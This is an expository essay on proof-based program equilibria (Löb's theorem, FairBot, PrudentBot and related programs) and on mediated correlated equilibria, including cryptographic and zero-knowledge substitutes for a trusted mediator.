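The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Call a statement *self-fulfilling* if a proof of it would make it true. Löb's theorem says that if a proof system can prove that a statement is self-fulfilling, it can prove the statement itself.

The statement "the two copies of `prove` cooperate" is self-fulfilling. If it had a proof, each copy would find the proof and cooperate, as it is programmed to do. The proof system can derive this from the program's text. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove that the copies cooperate, which is the proof each copy is searching for.

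The theorem can seem like a trick, so here is how the argument works in this case, ignoring the budget for now. It starts with a sentence, L: "If L is provable, the two copies cooperate." L can refer to itself by the same device that lets a contract describe its own full text.

1. Suppose that L has a proof. The system can then prove what L says, which is that if L is provable, the copies cooperate.
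2. The system can also check the proof of L, and so it can prove that L is provable.
3. From these two results it can prove that the copies cooperate.
4. Once there is a proof that the copies cooperate, they find it and cooperate.
5. So if L is provable, the copies cooperate. But that is exactly what L says, so steps 1 to 4 amount to a proof of L.
6. L is therefore provable, and by step 5 the copies cooperate.

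Step 1 only assumes that L has a proof, and step 5 gives one. The system can do all of this reasoning itself, so nobody outside it has to confirm the conclusion.

Only step 4 depends on the programs. If no step did, the same argument would prove any statement, including Goldbach's conjecture. The corresponding step for the conjecture would be that if it is provable, it is true. We believe this because we trust the system, but by Löb's theorem the system can prove it only if it can already prove the conjecture. For `prove`, step 4 follows from a line of code, not from an assumption that whatever the system proves is true.

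Critch and colleagues mention a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. If the patient knows this and reasons well enough about their own beliefs, they come to believe in the cure, and it works.

### Different programs, and a test for pushovers

Vladimir Slepnev first proved that such programs cooperate with themselves, in an unpublished draft. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues developed the idea into a theory in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their FairBot is `prove` without a budget, so it cooperates if a proof of any length exists. No computer could run it as written, since an unsuccessful search would never end, but leaving out the budget makes the logic much simpler.

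The argument doesn't need the two programs to be identical; one charity could write its program in Python and the other in C++. Let A be the statement that Ashby's program cooperates with Brook's, and B the statement that Brook's cooperates with Ashby's. Ashby's code makes A true if there is a proof of B, and Brook's code makes B true if there is a proof of A. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so it makes both true. The joint statement is therefore self-fulfilling, and by Löb's theorem it is provable.

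The charities can even use different proof systems, as long as both systems can prove everything that some common core proves and the core is strong enough for the argument. Barasz and colleagues give an extreme example in which one program assumes that Peano Arithmetic is free of contradictions, the other assumes that it contains one, and the two still cooperate. But a program's protection from exploitation depends on its axioms, and the second program's false assumption leaves it exposed. An opponent could search for a contradiction in arithmetic and cooperate only if it found one. The second program would "prove" that this opponent cooperates, and so would cooperate with it. Because the search never succeeds, the opponent would defect and the second program would lose 1.

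FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, when it could defect and earn 3. Filan had the same complaint about `echo`. Barasz and colleagues answer it with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- the opponent defects against a constant defector.

A constant cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and no agent can exploit it. The paper shows that an agent must check how its opponent treats third parties if it is to reach mutual cooperation with FairBot and still defect against constant cooperators. This result covers agents whose actions depend only on what is provable about their opponents' behaviour.

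The second test needs a stronger theory than the first. Suppose PrudentBot meets FairBot and has to prove that FairBot defects against a constant defector. FairBot does defect, but only because Peano Arithmetic contains no proof that the constant defector cooperates. So PrudentBot has to prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so showing that Peano Arithmetic fails to prove even one statement would show that it is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

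PrudentBot therefore runs its second test in Peano Arithmetic plus an axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Peano Arithmetic proves that a constant defector defects. If it also proved that the constant defector cooperates, it would be inconsistent, which the new axiom rules out. So FairBot finds no proof that the constant defector cooperates, and it defects. If PrudentBot used plain Peano Arithmetic for both tests, it would defect even against its own copy.

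### Proofs of limited length

An actual program has to stop searching at some point, and that could break the circle. Checking a proof inside the system, as in step 2, takes a further proof, which can be longer than the first. If the final proof were longer than *k* characters, the programs would never find it.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows that the proof fits within the budget when *k* is large. Let p(*k*) be a statement about programs with budget *k*, such as "two copies of `prove` with budget *k* cooperate". Suppose the system can prove that, for every *k*, a proof of p(*k*) with at most f(*k*) characters would make p(*k*) true. If f(*k*) grows fast enough, the system proves p(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. If a written-out check of a proof is at most proportional in length to the proof, f(*k*) only has to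 grow faster than the logarithm of *k*. For `prove`, f(*k*) is *k*, which grows much faster than that.

The logarithm comes from the number of digits needed to write *k*, which has to appear in the proof. The steps of the argument are the same for every budget, and the proof changes mainly in that number. Going from a budget of a million to a budget of a trillion adds six digits to *k* and allows a million times as many characters. The budget therefore eventually exceeds the overhead, although the theorem doesn't give the threshold.

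Critch extends the result to programs that different people wrote in different ways. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof, within its budget, that the other will cooperate. The budget must grow with the length of the opponent's text, because statements about a longer program take more characters to write and prove. Any two programs that meet these conditions cooperate with each other once their budgets are large enough.

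He also describes two such programs running in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment. Ashby's program has already finished its proof when Brook's is about to print, but Brook's can't then print D and collect 3, because Ashby's has proved what Brook's will print, and a sound system proves only truths. A program that printed D at this point would be a different program, and Ashby's would have found no proof that it cooperates. Gauthier's critics pointed to the temptation to drop the disposition once the partner has committed itself. That temptation can't arise here, because the proof covers the last moment as well as the earlier ones.

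The result also does not require certainty about the opponent's action. In a version that Critch and colleagues describe, the program searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability *q*. Two copies of this program then both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90 per cent when *q* is 0.95.

### Programs that behave unlike their descriptions

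The mirror image of `prove` cooperates unless it finds a proof, within its budget, that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues call it CUPOD, but here it is called `presume` because it presumes innocence. It is in one sense the nicer of the two, because it defects only after proving that its opponent will defect too, and so never exploits anyone.

Two copies of `presume` nevertheless defect against each other if their budget is large. The argument above also works with "defect" in place of "cooperate". A proof that both copies defect would make them defect, so such a proof exists, and they find it. The suspicious programs get 2 each and the trusting ones get 0. With a tiny budget, two copies of `presume` find no proof and cooperate, so here a greater ability to reason makes both worse off.

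Critch and colleagues see this as a warning for human institutions. Two organisations may be getting along mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If they become more transparent to each other, an expectation of defection could become self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations adopt a policy more like `prove`, cooperating once they know that the other side will, before becoming more transparent.

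Intuition is unreliable even for specialists. The same paper describes a program that defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". The paper's answer to an exercise marked as easy is that this program cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates. But Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough budget, the program defects against everyone. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. A proof of the program's statement would make it defect, so "I cooperate" would be false and the whole statement would be true, whatever the opponent does. The statement is therefore self-fulfilling, and the program finds a proof of it.

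### `prove` against `presume`

Critch and colleagues conjectured that `prove` defects against `presume` while `presume` cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. Löb's theorem doesn't help, because neither program searches for a proof of an obviously self-fulfilling statement. They considered an argument from symmetry, since each program is the other with C and D swapped, but the proof checker might not treat the two letters alike.

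Duclaux and colleagues choose a proof system in which the argument works. Their system, S, is Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each action, and an extra axiom under which one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout any proof in S produces another valid proof of the same length. This is because the rules of logic don't depend on which symbol appears where, the axioms of Peano Arithmetic contain neither symbol, and the extra axiom becomes a mirror version that S also includes.

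If we exchange C and D everywhere in two programs, including in the statements they search for, each new search succeeds if and only if the old one did, so both programs now take the opposite actions. If the two programs are `prove` and `presume`, the exchange turns each into the other, which gives the same match with the players' positions swapped. `presume` must therefore do the opposite of what `prove` does. Because no program can exploit `prove`, it can't cooperate while `presume` defects. So at every budget, `prove` defects and `presume` cooperates.

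With large budgets, the payoffs (the row program's first) are:

| | Constant cooperator | Constant defector | `prove` | `presume` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **`prove`** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, −1 |
| **`presume`** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The symmetry result is a theorem about S. In a system where one action has a longer name than the other, the two searches might run out at different budgets, so the argument would not work as written.

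Arguments of this sort go wrong easily, so Duclaux and colleagues wrote all of theirs in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. AI agents based on large language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months, but the kernel checks their proofs as strictly as proofs written by people. A reader has to trust only the kernel, an existing library of logic, and ten definitions that fix what the theorems are about.

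About 96,000 of the lines prove one part of step 2, that S can check its own proofs with checks of limited length. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the length of a check is proportional to the length of the proof. The Lean version establishes a much weaker limit, a polynomial of degree 16. This is still enough because the argument applies the limit only to proofs that are very short compared with *k*.

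### Why it can cost more to certify a failed search

Duclaux and colleagues settle 69 of the 78 pairings they analyse among twelve programs. The other nine all raise the same difficulty, which is that one program's action depends on a search failing and the other program has to prove that it fails.

A certificate that a proof search failed can't always fit within the search's own length limit. Anybody can run the search to the end and see that it finds nothing, but a record of the run is not a short proof. Consider a program that looks for a proof, of at most *k* characters, that it will defect. If it finds one, it cooperates; if not, it defects. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate, and a sound system would have proved a falsehood. So the search fails and the program defects. Now suppose that every failed search came with a proof, of at most *k* characters, of what the program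 does as a result. There would then be such a proof that this program defects, and the search would have found it, which contradicts the fact that the search fails.

This argument doesn't establish how much longer the certificate has to be. For the nine pairings, that depends on the length of a proof in S that no proof of at most *n* characters ends in a contradiction. S can prove this for each *n*, because there are only finitely many cases to check. Logicians know that the proof needs at least *n* raised to some small positive power characters. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether roughly *n* characters are enough.

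PrudentBot has the same problem once it has a budget. Without budgets, it moved to a stronger theory to prove that FairBot's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues build a version that makes both of its checks within *k* characters, which answers a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. Nobody knows how this version fares against its own copy. Each copy has to prove that the other would defect against a constant defector, which the other would do because a search of budget *k* fails. Both copies cooperate and get 2 if a certificate of that failure fits within the budget; otherwise both defect and get 0.

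### Cooperation that nobody can prove in time

Two copies of the budgeted PrudentBot may therefore defect even though each would cooperate if it could confirm what the other is like. The main objection to demanding proof is that a statement can be true even when others cannot establish it. Suppose the charities' programs each contain an instruction to cooperate on finding a proof, but it sits among millions of lines of other code that might override it. Even if nothing overrides it, every proof of this may be longer than the budget. Both programs would then defect, and each charity would lose the 2 it would have had. Programs that merely run each other would not need to know why the other cooperates.

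Defenders again reply that owners can choose to submit a program whose cooperation can be proved. `prove` encourages this because it doesn't reward a cooperator whose "spaghetti code" it can't verify. Critch and colleagues add that `prove` gives owners a reason to submit programs that reward verifiable cooperation, because it cooperates with them.

A simulation by Duclaux and colleagues offers some support for this view. They took eight programs with full access to each other's text, including `prove`, `presume` and the two constant programs, and let each program's share of a population grow when it earned more than the average. From every random starting mixture they tried, the population ended up cooperating fully. In some runs only `prove` survived, and in most it survived alongside constant cooperators and a version of tit for tat. Constant defectors can invade a population of constant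 cooperators, but none of the eight programs earns more against a population of `prove` than `prove` itself does. The outcome depends somewhat on which programs are included. With ten instead of eight, 97.5 per cent of the populations reached full cooperation. These runs assume that certificates of failure don't fit within the budget. If they do fit, the eight programs reach full cooperation in 95.9 per cent of populations. None of the runs deducts anything from a program's earnings for the computing time its search takes.

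Running `prove` as written would take an enormous amount of computation. With an alphabet of 100 characters there are 10^100 texts of length 50, and a useful proof would be far longer. Duclaux and colleagues use mathematical argument to establish what each search would find, because running the searches would be impractical. Critch and colleagues point out that the order of the search doesn't affect the theorem. If both programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a version with a well-guided search could run on an ordinary computer, but leave open how far the two programs could then differ.

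So an owner can supply a proof as well as write clear code, and the other side then only has to check the proof. This brings back some of the need for coordination that made `match` fragile, but the parties need only compatible proof systems and a suitable hint, not the same text.

Critch and colleagues imagine a signed statement that does the same job for human institutions. Two organisations each adopt a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will, and each lets the other's inspectors confirm the policy. They then sign a document saying that, given the inspection records, both will cooperate. The document is a prediction rather than a contract, and it provides no means of enforcement. The two policies make the prediction true as long as the members of both organisations read the document and can follow the reasoning.

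The reply is weaker where the owner didn't cause the difficulty. The two PrudentBots' programs are clear and only a few lines long, but that doesn't help them. The natural remedy is a larger budget for the check that concerns a failed search, which would serve the same purpose as the stronger theory. How much larger the budget must be depends on the open question about certificates.

### Whether proof and simulation mix

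A charity that demands proof can still cooperate with one that relies on simulation. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* covers this case with `prove` and `echo`. If `prove` finds a proof that `echo` is certain to cooperate with it, `prove` cooperates. `echo` either cooperates blindly or runs `prove` and copies its answer, so it cooperates too. A proof that `echo` is certain to cooperate would therefore make that statement true, and by Löb's theorem this means the statement is provable. `prove` finds the proof if its budget is large enough. There is no regress, because `prove` searches for proofs about `echo` and never runs it.

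The pair is also an equilibrium if ε is at most 2/3. The charity that faces `echo` can't get more than 2, for the same reasons as when both submitted `echo`. The charity that faces `prove` gets at most 2 if its program provably cooperates and at most 0 otherwise.

Mutual cooperation with `prove` is harder for other simulating programs. Duclaux and colleagues include one called DBot, which cooperates with exactly those programs in their set of eight that defect against a constant defector. `prove` is one of them, so DBot cooperates with it. But `prove` must prove that DBot will cooperate before it cooperates in return, and DBot cooperates only because `prove`'s search for a proof that the constant defector will cooperate fails. DBot can determine this by running the search to its end, whereas `prove` needs a proof of the failure that fits within its budget. Both programs cooperate if there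 is such a proof. Otherwise, `prove` defects while DBot cooperates, and DBot's owner gets −1.

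## The view that a mediator's rule must be known and its draws hidden

The programs described so far deal with each other directly, and most of them do better the more they can find out. When two players instead take advice from a third party, they may cooperate only as long as neither finds out too much. A mediator that advises each player in private has to let both players know how it chooses its advice, but keep each from knowing what it advised the other.

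### Aumann's example

The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974, and his example is a version of the game of chicken. Suppose Ashby and Brook are planning fundraising appeals for the same week. Each can yield by running a small appeal or dare by running a large one. If both run large ones, donors get annoyed and give nothing. The payoffs, with the row charity's first, are:

| | Other yields | Other dares |
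|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each charity does best by doing the opposite of what the other does, so there are two Nash equilibria in which one dares and the other yields. In a third, each independently yields with probability 2/3 and gets an average payoff of about 4.67.

The charities can do better with a mediator that has three cards, marked yield/yield, yield/dare and dare/yield. It draws one at random and tells each charity only its own half. If Ashby hears "dare", it knows Brook heard "yield", so daring earns 7 and yielding would earn 6. If Ashby hears "yield", Brook is equally likely to have heard either word. Obeying earns Ashby (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, while daring earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Ashby therefore obeys in both cases, and so does Brook. Each charity averages (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

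A distribution over joint actions is a *correlated equilibrium* if each player, told only its own part, does best to follow it. Wang (2025), in *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator*, writes the condition as an inequality. For each player, each action *a* that the mediator may recommend to it, and each alternative *a*′,

Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) *u*(*a*′, *b*),

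where *p* is the probability of a joint recommendation, *u* is the player's payoff, and the sums run over everything the mediator may have recommended to the others, *b*.

To check this inequality, Ashby needs to know only that *s*, the chance that Brook has heard "yield" when Ashby has, is at most 2/3, because Ashby obeys if 6*s* + 2(1 − *s*) ≥ 7*s*. It doesn't need to know that there are three equally likely cards. Aumann's rule makes *s* 1/2, which leaves a margin for doubt. A mediator could raise each charity's average to 5.25 by adding a second yield/yield card, but *s* would then be exactly 2/3. A charity that heard "yield" would earn the same on average whether it obeyed or dared, and the slightest suspicion of a third yield/yield card would make it dare.

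### When a player learns the draw

Suppose Ashby can compute which card the mediator has drawn. When the card is yield/yield, Ashby now dares and earns 7 instead of 6. On the other two cards it still does best to obey. Its average rises to about 5.33 and Brook's falls to 3.67. Brook can't defend itself even if it discovers the leak, because Ashby will dare whenever Brook is told to yield, and Brook's best response is still to yield and earn 2.

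If both charities can see the card, neither will follow yield/yield, since each would rather dare against a partner that yields. More generally, players follow a draw they all know only if it is a Nash equilibrium. A mediator with public draws can therefore only choose among Nash equilibria. In this game, the highest average payoff that both charities can get this way is 4.67, which they could get without a mediator.

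The equilibrium therefore depends on the players knowing the mediator's rule, and it fails if they also know the draw. They can be allowed mixed-strategy simulation of the mediator but not pure-strategy simulation. The mediator can publish its whole program, and the charities can run it with fresh random numbers as often as they like, as long as the mediator keeps its own seed secret.

### What testing the mediator can show

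If the mediator doesn't publish its program, Ashby can ask for trial draws in which it sees both halves of each card. It wants to rule out a value of *s* above 2/3. Suppose *s* is in fact above 2/3, and Ashby collects *n* draws in which its own half reads "yield". Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability. Here it implies that Brook's half reads "yield" in half of these draws or fewer with probability at most

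e^(−2*n*(1/6)²) = e^(−*n*/18),

since 1/6 is the gap between 2/3 and 1/2. With 83 draws, this comes to just under 1 per cent. Aumann's rule tells Ashby to yield two times in three, so collecting 83 takes about 125 draws in all. (The inequality is cautious. When *s* is exactly 2/3, the true chance is about one in a thousand.)

A test this strict would also reject half of all honest mediators. If *s* is 1/2, the observed frequency in 83 draws is as likely to be above one half as below it. Ashby could instead accept any frequency up to 7/12, midway between 1/2 and 2/3. To keep the risk of either mistake within 1 per cent, the same inequality then requires 332 draws in which the mediator tells Ashby to yield, or about 500 draws in all. Larger games are harder to test because each possible recommendation needs its own sample. If a mediator gives some piece of advice once in a thousand draws, Ashby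 would need about 83,000 draws to see it 83 times.

These figures are reliable only if the draws are independent and the mediator behaves in tests as it does in play. If the mediator uses each card fifty times in a row before drawing another, 125 observations contain only three pieces of evidence. A mediator that detected the tests could use Aumann's cards for them and send yield/yield the rest of the time. The program that later advises Ashby might also not be the one it tested. Ashby could keep records from real play instead of relying on tests, but there it sees only what Brook did, which may not be what the mediator told Brook to do.

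### A mediator that also collects reports

Aumann's mediator needs no information from the players. Other mediators collect private information and pass on some of it, so the players also need a reason to tell the truth. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2026) shows how a random rule can give them that reason, using the example of a seller on an online platform. The seller's software suits either general users or specialists, and only the seller knows which. There are two general users and one specialist, and at the going price each buys if the chance that the software suits them is at least one third.

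Suppose the buyers initially put the chance that it suits specialists at 20 per cent. The two general users buy and the specialist doesn't. Nothing the seller says can improve on two sales, because buyers would discount any claim that did. The platform can't check the seller's report either, but it can commit to this rule:

| Seller's report | Platform announces |
|---|---|
| "For general users" | "general" with probability 2/3, "unclear" with probability 1/3 |
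| "For specialists" | "specialist" with probability 1/3, "unclear" with probability 2/3 |

If the seller reports truthfully, the chance that the software suits specialists rises to exactly one third after "unclear", so all three buyers buy. "General" leads to two sales and "specialist" to one. Either report therefore brings 7/3 sales on average, so the seller has no reason to lie. The occasional announcement of "specialist", which brings the seller two fewer sales than "unclear", keeps the other announcements credible.

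The buyers have to know this rule, or they couldn't tell what "unclear" means. The seller must not know the draw before it reports. If it could compute how each report would turn out, it would choose whichever led to "unclear", and buyers would soon stop finding the word persuasive. If the platform could check the facts, it could raise average sales to 2.6. Corrao and Dai prove that whenever a mediator that can verify the facts would beat direct talk, a mediator that has to rely on reports does strictly worse than one that can verify.

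In a *communication equilibrium*, the same players report and act. Each player privately reports what it knows, receives a private recommendation, and does best by reporting truthfully and obeying. The mediator must deter double deviations, in which a player lies to get a more informative recommendation and then ignores it. All the players need to know how reports lead to recommendations, but the mediator must keep each player's report and recommendation from the others, except what they can infer from their own.

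Software that recommends rents is a controversial example. RealPage's program combined private data from competing landlords to suggest what each should charge. Dai and Merotto (2026) mention it in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, and find that whether a mediator can get competing firms to share anything useful depends on what the firms know. In their model, if each firm privately knows its own costs, no rule has any effect, whatever the range of possible costs. A high-cost firm wants to charge more, but it earns less on each sale and so gains less when rivals raise their prices. Any rule that made honest reporting worthwhile would have to give recommendations that the firms wouldn't follow.

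When each firm instead knows the demand for its own product, a rule can work if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. The mediator sets a cutoff, and when every firm reports demand below it, the mediator sometimes reveals this. A firm that reports low demand can expect lower prices from its rivals but learns something about them in return, while one that reports high demand can expect higher prices and learns nothing. No firm is worse off than it would be without the mediator. So a known rule and hidden draws are not always enough, because the players' interests may make every useful rule impossible.

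### A mediator that acts for those who delegate

*Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) studies a mediator that plays for anyone who authorizes it to. It can't force players to delegate, so they can still act for themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its rule could be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. The payoffs are the same as with `match`, but the mediator checks who has delegated instead of comparing texts, so an added comment doesn't prevent cooperation.

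Such a mediator can also improve on Aumann's cards. In the game of chicken, it could yield for both charities if both delegate, and dare for a charity that delegates alone. Each charity then gets 6 if both delegate, but at most 2 if it stays out while the other delegates. The mediator makes no random draw, so there is no draw to hide. Ashby would still like to dare once it knows that Brook will yield, but it has already handed its move to the mediator.

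Secrecy matters again if the mediator responds randomly to an outsider, as it would have to in rock-paper-scissors to hold the outsider to its minimax value.

A mediator that acts for players must therefore let them know its whole rule, including what it does when only one player delegates. That response never occurs in equilibrium, so players can't learn it from past play. They also need to know that the mediator controls the actions and won't change its rule after they have delegated, because a player such as Ashby can ignore bad advice but can't take back a move made on its behalf.

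### Why two players cannot simply talk instead

Players who don't trust any third party might try to generate the recommendations themselves. But two players can't replace Aumann's mediator with ordinary conversation alone. Suppose Ashby and Brook talk for as long as they like, and each then works out its own recommendation from the conversation and some private random numbers. Both know everything they said, so the two recommendations are independent given the conversation.

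If a conversation left both Ashby and Brook with some chance of daring, both would sometimes dare, which never happens with Aumann's cards. So every conversation must end with at least one charity certain to yield, and the other can work this out. Whenever both are due to yield, at least one therefore knows that the other will, and it does better to dare.

Wang, Rane and Ishwar (2013), in *On Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation for Realizing Correlated Equilibria in Games*, determine exactly which distributions two players can generate safely, even if one tries to cheat. If the players can speak simultaneously, the most they can do is hold a public lottery and then choose independently. For the lottery, both announce a random 0 or 1 at the same moment, and the result depends on whether the numbers match. This resembles the joint lottery in Kalai and colleagues' commitment devices,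 but those devices bind the players to the outcome, so knowing it does no harm.

If the players have to take turns speaking, they can only make independent choices. They can't even toss a coin together, since at least one of them can always influence the result.

### Cryptography in place of the mediator

The argument against conversation assumes that each player can work out whatever the conversation implies. Cryptography makes some of that work too hard to do in practice. In a protocol that Dodis, Halevi and Rabin published in 2000, one player prepares a list and the other picks from it. With Aumann's cards, it goes roughly as follows:

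1. Ashby shuffles the three cards, encrypts each half separately with a key that only it holds, and sends them to Brook.
2. Brook picks a card at random but can't read it. It scrambles the encryption of Ashby's half, so that Ashby will be able to decrypt it without recognising the card. It also adds a secret number to its own half, which this type of encryption allows without decrypting, and sends both halves back.
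3. Ashby decrypts both. It reads its own recommendation but sees Brook's only with the secret number added, and it returns that disguised result.
4. Brook subtracts its secret number and reads its recommendation.

Each charity also proves in zero knowledge that it followed the steps. At the end, both know the rule, and neither can feasibly learn what the other has read.

Ashby reads its recommendation first, though, and could then quit. To deter this, the protocol has Brook threaten to respond with whatever hurts Ashby most. In this game that response is to dare, which leaves Ashby with at most 2, whereas Ashby could expect 4 by continuing after it is told to yield. The threat is believable because Brook would want to dare anyway if it expected Ashby to yield. In other games the harshest response also hurts the player who makes it, so the other player may think the threat is empty and quit.

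*Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, 2010) defines what it means for a protocol to contain no empty threats and modifies this one to meet the definition. The proof covers only correlated equilibria that amount to a lottery over Nash equilibria, and only if no other such lottery is better for both players. Aumann's cards don't meet the first condition. A coin toss to decide which charity dares doesn't meet the second, because it gives each charity an average of 4.5, while the equilibrium in which they randomise independently gives each 4.67.

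### How many players it takes

With more players, private conversation can replace the mediator without cryptography, because the knowledge can be divided among them. In Wang's protocol for five or more players, three of them prepare a coded list of recommendations and give each player the key to their own codes. Two others pick an entry at random and pass on its coded recommendations. The three who prepared the list don't know which entry was picked, and the two who picked it can't read the other players' recommendations. Wang designed the protocol to handle probabilities such as √2/2, which a draw from a finite list can't produce. But the players have to send one another exact random numbers between 0 and 1, which can take infinitely many digits, so a computer could only approximate the protocol.

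Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, establish how many players such protocols need. They distinguish players who deviate for their own gain from malicious players, whose aims are unknown. The difference matters because an equilibrium can withstand the first kind and collapse under the second. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gives the example of a negotiation in which everyone gets 2 if all stay at the table. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Nobody gains by leaving when all the others stay, but one player who leaves anyway reduces the others' payoff from 2 to 0.

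The following table gives the smallest number of players for which a protocol can replace any mediator, if players deviate for gain only on their own and not in groups:

| What the players have | Nobody malicious | One malicious player |
|---|---|---|
| Private conversation | 4 | 7 |
| Private conversation, known payoffs and a punishment | 3 | 6 |
| Private conversation and broadcasts (approximate) | 3 | 5 |
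| Cryptography (approximate) | 2 | 5 |
| Cryptography and a trusted directory of keys (approximate) | 2 | 3 |

A *punishment* here is a way for the remaining players to leave everyone worse off than in the equilibrium. In the approximate versions, a player may gain a small amount by deviating. With fewer players than the table shows, some mediators can still be replaced, but there is always at least one game whose mediator cannot be. If groups of up to *k* players may deviate together and up to *t* others are malicious, private conversation can replace the mediator when there are more than 3*k* + 3*t* players.

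The multiples of three come from the problem of reaching agreement when some participants lie. If Ashby says Brook sent it one message and Brook claims to have sent another, a third charity can't tell which of them is lying.

In some three-player games, the players also can't fix in advance how long they will talk. Abraham and colleagues prove that any protocol with a maximum number of rounds for these games must reach a point where the threat of punishment no longer works. They conclude that two published protocols of this kind, Ben-Porath's for three players and Urbano and Vila's for two, can't be correct in general. Specialists evidently find it hard to check that a conversation does the same job as a mediator.

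The players still have to trust something. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their protocols require channels nobody can intercept and, in some cases, a trusted directory of everyone's encryption keys. They suggest people may find these easier to trust than an intermediary.

### Proving a rule without disclosing it

In the arguments so far, players had to know the mediator's rule because otherwise they couldn't tell whether to follow it. But Ashby only needed to know that *s* is at most 2/3. A mediator, or whoever designs its rule, may want to prove that bound and keep the rest of the rule secret.

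*Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) shows how to do this without a trusted intermediary and recounts how one intermediary failed. Goethe wanted to find out what a publisher would pay for a new poem, so he left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and invited the publisher to make an offer. The lawyer leaked the price, and the publisher offered exactly that.

In their simplest example, arithmetic replaces the lawyer. A seller picks a secret price between 0 and 7 and writes it in binary, so that 6 becomes 110. Everyone knows two randomly drawn numbers, *g* and *h*. For each 0 in the price, the seller publishes *g* raised to a secret random power, and for each 1, *h* raised to a secret random power, all modulo a large prime. The results look equally random, so the buyer learns nothing from them. The seller can't later pass off a 0 as a 1, because that requires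 knowing what power of *g* equals *h*, and nobody knows a fast way to find this with an ordinary computer.

Suppose the buyer then says that the item is worth 4 to it. The seller has to show that its price is at least 5, which is 101 in binary. A three-digit binary number is at least 5 exactly when its first digit is 1 and at least one of the other two is 1. The seller therefore proves that it knows the power of *h* behind the first published number, and the power of *h* behind one of the other two, without revealing which. The buyer then knows that the price is 5, 6 or 7, which it could have inferred from the refusal to sell. Canetti and colleagues say the calculations are light enough to run on a smartwatch.

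The same approach works for random rules. Instead of charging $17, a seller can charge $1,000 with probability 17/1,000 and nothing otherwise, so even a buyer who pays doesn't learn the price. To keep the draw fair, the seller first commits to a random number, the buyer then names another, and the two numbers together determine the result.

The 2026 version of the paper proves a general theorem that a designer can commit to any rule, prove that nobody loses by taking part or gains by lying, and later prove that the announced outcome follows from the rule. Its two main guarantees depend on standard cryptographic assumptions and a limit on each party's computing power. First, the probability is at most some small number ε that all the checks pass but the outcome doesn't come from a rule that has the proved properties and was fixed before the players reported. Second, if two rules both have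 those properties and give the same outcome, no program within the limit can distinguish which one the designer used with an advantage of more than ε. The honest parties' work grows very slowly as ε shrinks or the limit rises.

In the original version, Canetti and colleagues also sketched how to apply this to correlated equilibrium, but they later cut the sketch for brevity. A principal commits to a hidden rule that turns random digits into recommendations, and proves that each player does best to obey. After the digits are drawn, the principal privately sends each player a recommendation and a proof that the rule produced it. For Aumann's game, the principal would prove that when the charity hears "yield", its partner has heard "yield" with probability at most 2/3, and that when the charity hears "dare", this probability is at least 2/3. Unlike 500 trial draws, such a proof doesn't depend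 on the principal behaving the same way in tests as in play, because it is about the rule the principal has already committed to.

A proof that players will want to obey a rule may not cover everything they care about. For example, a rule that always tells Ashby to yield and Brook to dare passes both tests but gives Ashby a payoff of 2 every time. Before agreeing to follow a hidden rule, Ashby should ask for a proof that its own average payoff will be at least, say, 5. The method can supply a proof of any property that the principal can state formally and prove at reasonable length. However, the principal still sees every recommendation, and the proofs don't prevent it from telling Ashby what Brook has heard.

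### Correlated equilibrium without a mediator

Players who repeat a game many times and learn from regret can also reach correlated equilibria without a mediator, a protocol or any intention of coordinating, as Hart and Mas-Colell showed in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000).

Suppose Ashby has yielded in 60 rounds of the game of chicken, and Brook also yielded in 45 of them. Ashby earned 45 × 6 + 15 × 2 = 300 in those rounds. If it had dared in all 60 and Brook had played the same way, it would have earned 45 × 7 = 315. It therefore regrets yielding, and under Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure it switches to daring with a probability proportional to that regret. The regret disappears once Brook has yielded in at most two-thirds of the rounds in which Ashby did, the same limit as for Aumann's mediator. If every player follows the procedure, their regrets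 shrink towards zero, and the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria.

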